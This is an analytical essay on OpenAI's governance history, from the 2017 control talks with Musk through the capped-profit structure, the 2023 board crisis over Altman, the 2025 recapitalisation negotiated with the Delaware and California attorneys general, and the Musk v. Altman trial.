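Computing hardware turned out to be a bigger problem than salaries. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the smallest computing cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, and thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

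By July the founders agreed that they would probably need a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported after a meeting that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed. In August an OpenAI program beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game *Dota 2*, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

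They then spent six weeks arguing about who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, own between 50% and 60% of the company and appoint four directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three board seats between them. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. In September he had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose.

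Musk's promise to give up control was weaker than it sounded. His proposal required all but one of the existing directors to agree before anyone could join the board, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked the newcomers who were supposed to dilute his power. At the 2026 trial Musk still said that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said maybe it should pass to his children.

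Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. On 20 September they told Musk that his terms gave him a path to such control. They also had doubts about Altman, because they could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about their own shares. Nine minutes later Musk ended the talks. He told them to start their own company or continue with the nonprofit, and said he would not fund the nonprofit until they had committed to stay.

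The emails from that week are the most specific public evidence of what Holden Karnofsky wanted as a director. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported Altman as saying that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. If this second-hand account is accurate, the largest funder in effective altruism tried to use both its board seat and its money to keep OpenAI a pure charity. This probably changed little, because the talks had already collapsed over Musk's terms, and 18 months later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with Karnofsky still on the board.

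OpenAI still needed a way to pay for computers. In January 2018 Altman considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Some of the safety team worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote that becoming a for-profit would bring in investment, but that the investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, an idea Musk also favoured. Brockman replied to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that it should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

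Musk left the board in February 2018. By March, Altman was working on the idea that OpenAI eventually adopted. Four or five large corporations would invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in.

In April OpenAI published a charter, which gave the board a standard for judging the company. The charter stated that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. An ordinary company could hardly promise its shareholders that, and the promise implied that OpenAI's purpose was not its own survival.

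### The capped-profit company

OpenAI (2019) announced its new structure that March in *OpenAI LP*. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal form balanced this need against its mission. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, trace how the charity's control ran down through the structure as it stood in 2023:

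1. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had a board of directors and no owners.
2. It wholly owned a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which existed to manage the others.
3. OpenAI GP was the general partner of OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership the general partner makes the decisions, while the limited partners (here, investors and employees) share in the profits.
4. OpenAI LP owned most of another company, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft held the rest. OpenAI GP managed that company as well.

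The nonprofit could therefore control every level of the business without owning most of it. This control also protected its tax exemption. A federal appeals court, ruling on a Texas hospital partnership, had presumed that a charity's work through a partnership mainly serves its charitable purpose if the charity keeps control.

Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI warned investors in OpenAI LLC that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to, and that it would be wise to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

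OpenAI also tried to keep its directors free of conflicts of interest. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders: Karnofsky, Zilis, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors. These rules did not cover other loyalties. According to messages from the trial described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026), Zilis kept Musk informed of OpenAI's decisions after he left.

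Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake and was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board, which it had not taken up. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, and OpenAI was likely to spend some of the investment on Microsoft's cloud computing. By November 2023 Microsoft had put in $13 billion and owned 49% of OpenAI LLC. It still had no vote on the board but supplied most of OpenAI's money and much of its computing power.

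### Where the money would go

OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later ones. It never disclosed Microsoft's cap. Any returns above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. The table shows how the total proceeds of such a stake would be split between the investor and the nonprofit, and adds a hypothetical 20-fold cap for comparison.

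| Total proceeds of a $10 million stake | Investor (100-fold cap) | Nonprofit (100-fold cap) | Investor (20-fold cap) | Nonprofit (20-fold cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $200 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $200 million | $800 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $200 million | $2.8 billion |
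| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $200 million | $9.8 billion |

With a 100-fold cap, the nonprofit gets nothing from this stake until the investor has received 100 times the amount invested, but it gets most of the money if OpenAI becomes one of the best investments in history. OpenAI's leaders thought this was fair because they expected AGI to be worth far more than all the caps combined. Someone who doubted that AGI was coming would have seen OpenAI as an ordinary start-up that had made an unusual promise.

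The cap also did nothing to slow the company down. Until the investor in the example has received $1 billion, they have the same reason to want more profit as any other shareholder. So did employees, who also held capped stakes. The cap affected who would get the money only if OpenAI had unprecedented success, and until then the mission depended on the board.

### Five days in November

By late 2023 the board had shrunk to six. Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis had left, and Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst, had joined D'Angelo and McCauley as the outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held the other seats. Sutskever and the three outside directors therefore made up a majority, whereas on the eight-person board of 2019 a majority would have required five directors.

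Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever confided his worries about Altman. After some discussion, one of the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed, wrote a 52-page memo accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In his 2025 testimony, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had sent the memo only to the outside directors, using a disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

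On 17 November Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula One race when Sutskever told him on a video call that he had been fired. Altman asked how he could help. The board announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but its members gave few details in public. The board also removed Brockman as a director.

The board made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began working to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of Murati's later remarks at a Bloomberg conference. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026),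 which draws on Hao's book on OpenAI.

At a meeting with the board, executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought these were definitely not such circumstances. He testified that he had changed sides to prevent the company's destruction.

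Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the other seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

### Did effective altruism cause it?

Many people blamed the movement at once, and the backlash damaged its reputation. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published before Altman returned, said three of the six directors had deep ties to it. The case is strong for two of them, McCauley and Toner. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions, and William MacAskill had named her that year among its senior figures. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and now worked at a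 Georgetown University think tank that it funded. Both were also directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another organisation close to the movement.

D'Angelo is a much weaker example. He had voiced similar concerns about AI and was a business associate of Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor. The two had worked together at Facebook, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. OpenAI had told a journalist in September that "none of our board members are effective altruists", which is hard to reconcile with McCauley's position, although she may not have used the label herself.

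Supporters of this reading also point to a report that Toner co-wrote in October 2023. It discussed how the release of ChatGPT had pushed competitors to hurry or get around their own safety reviews. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported removing her. That quarrel may help explain the timing, because the critics would have lost a vote if Toner had left.

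In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about the links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and so to Anthropic. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, the deposition also covered talks about merging with Anthropic. These talks can be explained without a plot, though they look like the motive to someone who already suspects one. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, and a board facing the loss of its staff had an obvious reason to look for another team. Sutskever, who brought the complaint to the other directors, had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

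The directors who dismissed Altman gave different reasons. Within two weeks of the dismissal, Toner wrote that the board had acted because it could not supervise the company effectively, and denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work. At the trial, she cited "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of her testimony, McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and of repeated crises that she blamed on Altman.

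Murati's testimony is more useful than that of the former directors, who have an interest in defending their own decision. She had worked to reverse Altman's dismissal, but her testimony still supported the stated reason for it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos". She said he once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

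The directors' evidence in 2023 was weaker than these accounts suggest. Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati. He had not checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, or verified Murati's story that Altman had lost an earlier job at Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's later testimony supports the central claim about the lawyers, but much of the memo was hearsay when the directors acted on it.

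Altman rejected the charge, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled people, and that Altman said he did not agree with them. Musk brought the lawsuit as a rival who wanted Altman removed, so the jury heard the worst of him. But Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before any lawsuit, and two of the four witnesses had wanted Altman back.

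The evidence suggests that the board dismissed Altman over candour and trust. The complaint started with Sutskever and Murati, neither of whom came from effective altruism. D'Angelo, who had only loose ties to the movement, voted for the dismissal and kept his seat. It is harder to say what directors without the movement's concerns would have done in Toner's and McCauley's seats. They might have hired an outside investigator, warned Altman, or accepted his explanations because the business was doing so well. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to worry when the chief executive seems to mislead people about a safety review. McCauley made this point when she testified that the stakes were about to get a lot higher.

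Effective altruism therefore probably affected how seriously Toner and McCauley took the complaint, but was not its source. This influence still mattered, because the board would have split three to three if either had voted the other way. It came through formal power, as Open Philanthropy had hoped in 2017, although the two were acting as directors and there is no sign that the funder instructed them.

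### Votes without money or staff

Altman later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own. When the remark came up at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer had him clarify that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. That is legally correct, as nobody overruled the directors and the legal structure worked as its designers had intended. Aprill and her co-authors nonetheless conclude that Altman had so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

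The threat to leave was powerful because most of the staff were threatening to join Microsoft, where they could have done much the same work under Altman for an ordinary company that no charity controlled. The directors would have been left in charge of an organisation that no longer mattered much. If the staff had dispersed instead, the directors could have kept OpenAI's models and rebuilt slowly, or decided that the world was better off without the company. Toner's remark about OpenAI's destruction makes sense if she assumed the staff would disperse, and it fits a charter that puts humanity ahead of the company.

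Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. It is easy to sign a letter that nearly everyone else is signing. Murati thinks OpenAI would probably have fallen apart, though she is also explaining her own decision to bring Altman back. Aprill and colleagues point out that the letter would have meant more coming from people with no financial interest in the outcome. Investors had recently valued the company at between $80 billion and $90 billion, and many employees stood to make a lot of money from their shares.

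This was a weakness of the 2019 design. OpenAI had moved most of its staff into the for-profit company and given them stakes in it to compete for talent. Those stakes also gave employees a reason to side with investors in a dispute with the board. OpenAI had limited the stakes of its directors, but not those of its employees, who could make the directors' votes useless by leaving. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* observes that the board did not anticipate the employees' power. A charity that owns a hospital faces a milder version of this problem, because it keeps the building if the doctors resign.

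Better preparation might still have changed the result. Semafor cites an early report that the directors had apparently consulted neither lawyers nor communications specialists, and Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors appointed Murati interim chief executive, and she turned against them almost at once. Toner later said that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the wind. If Murati had told the staff in the first few hours what she had told Sutskever, some of them might have hesitated to sign. Secrecy kept Altman from stopping the dismissal, but it also left the directors with almost no allies when they announced it.

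Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He was right about the fragility, but the EA motive had little to do with it, because the employees would have sent the same letter to a board with different motives.

The pressure also changed who sat on the board. Aprill and colleagues presumed that Taylor and Summers were friendlier to Altman and the employees than the departing directors had been. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. The nonprofit kept all its formal powers, but very few people could sue if the new board neglected the mission. The ousted directors might have been able to, though Delaware law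 made that doubtful. Otherwise, enforcement fell mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

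## Charitable assets: OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk v. Altman trial

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to decide whether a charity may give up such control, and what it should get in return.

Charitable assets are the money, property and rights that a charity holds and must use for its stated purpose. The charity can sell them, but it should receive a fair price and must use the proceeds for the same purpose. California courts treat money given to a charity as if the donor had expressly limited it to the purposes in the charity's founding documents. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation declares its property "irrevocably dedicated" to charitable purposes.

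The rule can still apply after a charity changes its stated purpose. OpenAI also wrote in its certificate that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but later removed that clause. Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues (2025), in *Petition for Attorney General Action*, argue that the old purpose still binds anything OpenAI received or built before the change. Fred Blackwell runs the San Francisco Foundation, and the other signatories include leaders of California charities, foundations and labour groups. Their argument follows from the general rule, but the words "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion, and the petitioners accept that open-source AI raises concerns.

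### Who can enforce the rule

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Blackwell and his co-signatories argued that Delaware law covers OpenAI's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and meetings, but that California has the stronger claim over the assets because OpenAI built them up there. The two offices worked together, so they didn't have to settle which state had the stronger claim.

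Private individuals have few legal ways to challenge how a charity uses its assets. Musk asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorney general's office refused in April 2025. The office also said that the Internal Revenue Service should decide whether OpenAI still deserved its tax exemption.

The petitioners pointed to a precedent from the 1990s. When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies, California regulators made them transfer the full value of their charitable assets, worth billions of dollars, to new independent foundations. OpenAI replied that those cases relied on a statute about health facilities, which does not apply to an AI lab. That weakens the precedent, but it doesn't remove the general duty to protect charitable assets, which is older than the statute.

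### Why control may be worth more than shares

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit moved its staff, software and computers into the new for-profit arm. The nonprofit had received almost $50 million in donations and grants the year before, and its researchers had just built GPT-2. OpenAI says that an independent valuer set a fair price for the transfer and that the nonprofit received a capped stake in the business as payment, in addition to its right to all profits above the caps. OpenAI considers these two financial interests the nonprofit's main assets.

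Blackwell and his co-signatories wanted to add the nonprofit's right to direct the company. This seems correct. Buyers of ordinary companies usually pay extra for a controlling stake because it lets them choose the managers and the strategy, and OpenAI's nonprofit could appoint everyone who ran the business while owning very little of it. The right also served the charity's purpose directly. A charity that sells a hospital can use the money to build another, but if OpenAI's nonprofit sold its power to stop a dangerous release, it could hardly buy the same power at another leading lab.

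The right is much harder to price because there is no market for control of an AI lab with a charitable mission. In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the petitioners wanted any valuation to start there. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising. It added that even a genuine bid would be irrelevant if the nonprofit was keeping control, because nobody would then be buying control. An offer is weak evidence of value if the bidder expects the owner to refuse it, but nobody had produced a better figure.

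The right to profits above the caps is almost as hard to price, because no valuer can tell a 1% chance of enormous profits from a 0.1% chance. If there was a 1% chance that OpenAI would one day earn $10 trillion beyond the caps, the right was worth $100 billion before any discount for the wait. If the chance was 0.1%, it was worth $10 billion.

### The first plan and its opponents

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI meant to restructure. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In December OpenAI published its plan, under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

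The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special control over the company. Press reports in January 2025 put its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and were discussing a valuation of $340 billion, so the stake would have been between 9% and 19% of the company. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their power over the business, because only shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's public purpose.

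One group of critics backed an April 2025 open letter called Not For Private Gain. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Under the old structure, the mission came before profit, the nonprofit managed the business, and the nonprofit alone would govern AGI once it existed. The critics compared this with OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which dropped all three.

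The San Francisco Foundation's petition, sent to California the same month, instead asked the attorney general to stop the restructuring, investigate where the charity's assets had gone, and move them to charities with no connection to OpenAI. The petitioners thought the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 had shown that the existing board could not protect the assets.

If they were right about the board, fighting to preserve its formal powers would achieve little, and the public would do better to take the money. But someone who fears dangerous AI more than lost profits will want a charity to control OpenAI, even a weak charity, because no grant programme can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The petition left unclear whether the new charities would take over the right to control OpenAI or only receive payment for it.

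On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said in OpenAI (2025) that the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Delaware attributed the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. Their involvement was probably decisive, because they were the only people in the dispute who clearly could have gone to court on the public's behalf, though critics gave them arguments and made it politically easier for them to act. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself against Musk's takeover bid. In February the *Financial Times* had reported that the company was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights for that purpose.

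### The argument that the mission needs capital

OpenAI's fullest defence is a letter its lawyers sent to California ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's charter says that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it must itself be at the cutting edge.
2. Donations cannot pay for that. GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which came out two years earlier.
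3. OpenAI's rivals have no charitable mission and far more money. In 2025 Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI and Meta up to $65 billion.
4. Investors want ordinary shares. Many refused to join OpenAI's recent funding rounds because its capped stakes were hard to understand, and those who did invest made their money conditional on a new structure.
5. If OpenAI falls behind, a few companies that answer only to their owners will control AGI, and the mission will fail.

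In his letter to staff of 5 May, Altman made the same case on a larger scale, writing that making AI available to everyone already required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. He thought the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

The lawyers' claim about costs is largely right but overstated. They wrote that GPT-3 had cost billions of dollars to develop, which is hard to believe because Microsoft had invested only $1 billion by then. But needing capital does not mean the charity had to give up control, and OpenAI accepted this when it reversed its plan. It is also unclear how much the caps hurt OpenAI, which raised $13 billion from Microsoft and reached a valuation of $157 billion while they were in place.

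Altman's point about competition partly undermines his own case. The caps mattered only if OpenAI became a runaway success, which is less likely if several strong companies share the market, so investors should mind the caps less. Investors may still dislike an unfamiliar contract, but that is a weaker reason to take an asset away from a charity.

The first step in the argument is also open to doubt. In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that is close to AGI, so its mission might, in some circumstances, require it not to build AGI itself. OpenAI would answer that none of the companies spending the most on AI shares its mission. Anthropic makes a similar argument about OpenAI, and each company can use the other to justify raising more money.

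OpenAI replied to the legal charges that it had diverted nothing, since the nonprofit received fair value in 2019 and had dedicated its stakes to charity ever since. Its letter gives no figure for that valuation. OpenAI also argued that charities may own businesses that make money for other people, and gave the example of the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison gives OpenAI only limited support, because Mozilla owns its company outright, while OpenAI's charity had been left with a small share of the profits. Blackwell and his co-signatories, citing press reports, say that Microsoft was entitled to 49% of profits and the nonprofit to 2% until Microsoft had received $92 billion.

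OpenAI had a stronger case when it denied that it was proposing a "conversion" or an end to nonprofit control, but only because it had changed its plan four weeks after receiving the petition.

### What the charity gave up and what it received

In September 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake valued at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

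The $130 billion is more than four times the sum reported in January, but much of the increase came from the rise in OpenAI's value. At its October 2024 valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth $41 billion.

Whether this was a fair exchange depends mostly on how successful OpenAI becomes. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the equity, plus the right to everything above the caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the total of the caps. The table uses $1 trillion in total payouts as an example of the point at which all the caps would have taken effect, and it excludes the warrant.

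| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $320 billion | $338 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation gains from the exchange unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. Above that, the Foundation loses heavily. The warrant might make up some of the loss, since a tenfold rise from $500 billion would make OpenAI worth around $5 trillion. But the Foundation would then need to own about 80% of the company to match what it gave up, and OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers.

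If OpenAI's leaders were right in 2019 about how much AGI would be worth, the exchange cost the charity an enormous amount of money. They would presumably answer that investors would never have funded such a success under the old terms, so the charity would realistically have received most of the profit from a much smaller company. That is possible, and an independent valuer should test such claims. Moelis advised Delaware on the transaction. According to its memorandum, California relied on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was fair or reasonable for the nonprofit.

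### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI the day before the recapitalisation, and Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection with very similar terms. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court because he had obtained concessions on charitable assets and safety. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that the two offices had earlier warned OpenAI about safety, and that just before the deal OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT treats users in a mental health crisis. It infers that these changes, along with private negotiations, helped persuade the two offices.

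The main commitments are these:

- The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, and publishes OpenAI's charter as its guide to carrying out that mission.
- The nonprofit holds special Class N shares. While it keeps them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company needs its consent to change the mission or sell the business.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
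- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must lend the nonprofit staff, research and AI models free of charge when it reasonably needs them. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
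- The company reports to the public every year on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.
- The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control, and pays for any experts the state hires to review it.

The rule on safety decisions is the most valuable of these. The directors of an ordinary PBC may put revenue ahead of safety when they release a model, but OpenAI's directors would violate the company's certificate of incorporation if they did so. An attorney general could also act against the nonprofit's directors for allowing it, which would have been impossible under the first plan.

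These arrangements have gaps. The rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with a safety mission. Part of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI has not published. The attorney general receives notice of major changes but cannot veto them, and would have to go to court to stop one. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares. The list of events that require notice doesn't explicitly mention this, though it would probably count as a change of control.

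### Is the nonprofit's control real?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory", since nothing shows that the nonprofit has ever made the company follow its values. He overstates the evidence, because the nonprofit made one famous attempt in November 2023. But that attempt lasted less than a week, which supports his conclusion.

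Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) is more favourable. It still describes the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. The table summarises its comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | First plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
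| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | The choice of directors, and safety decisions |
| Would the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Is there a promise to help a careful rival that is ahead? | Yes, in the charter | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, and all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, and a warrant |

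They most regret that the nonprofit lost the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it. The new agreement removed that exclusion. They also worry that the warrant rewards speed. If the share price has to rise tenfold within 15 years for the warrant to pay out, the Foundation loses money by delaying a product, and the Foundation's own committee decides on delays.

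The biggest practical problem is that the two boards overlap. At the time of the recapitalisation, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors means little if its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain points out that such a power might mainly protect the directors from large shareholders like Microsoft. The memorandum addresses the overlap with annual training for directors on their separate duties, provided partly by the company's own compliance chief.

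Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. The Foundation can make removal difficult, and it would choose any replacement. If it votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes.

The memorandum does nothing to prevent staff from threatening to leave, which is how the board's decision was undone in 2023. Staff now hold ordinary shares with no cap, so they have more to lose from a decision that lowers the company's value. However, the Safety and Security Committee would be postponing a product, which is much less likely to cause a revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive. Weissman therefore goes too far in calling the nonprofit's control illusory. The nonprofit has strong legal powers over safety, but most of the people who hold them have good reasons not to use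 them. Not For Private Gain suggested early signs of whether they would, such as full-time staff for the committee and a chief executive for the Foundation other than Altman.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued in August 2024, before Delaware opened its review. He didn't need the attorney general's permission because he claimed that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching that trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board.

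The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early years, which said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it.

OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had donated without conditions. They said he had demanded control, stopped giving money when the others refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. In emails from 2017, Musk asked for a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI, which weakens his claim that the founders betrayed him by creating one. The emails matter much less to whether the public lost something, because Musk's motives do not change what a charity owes its beneficiaries.

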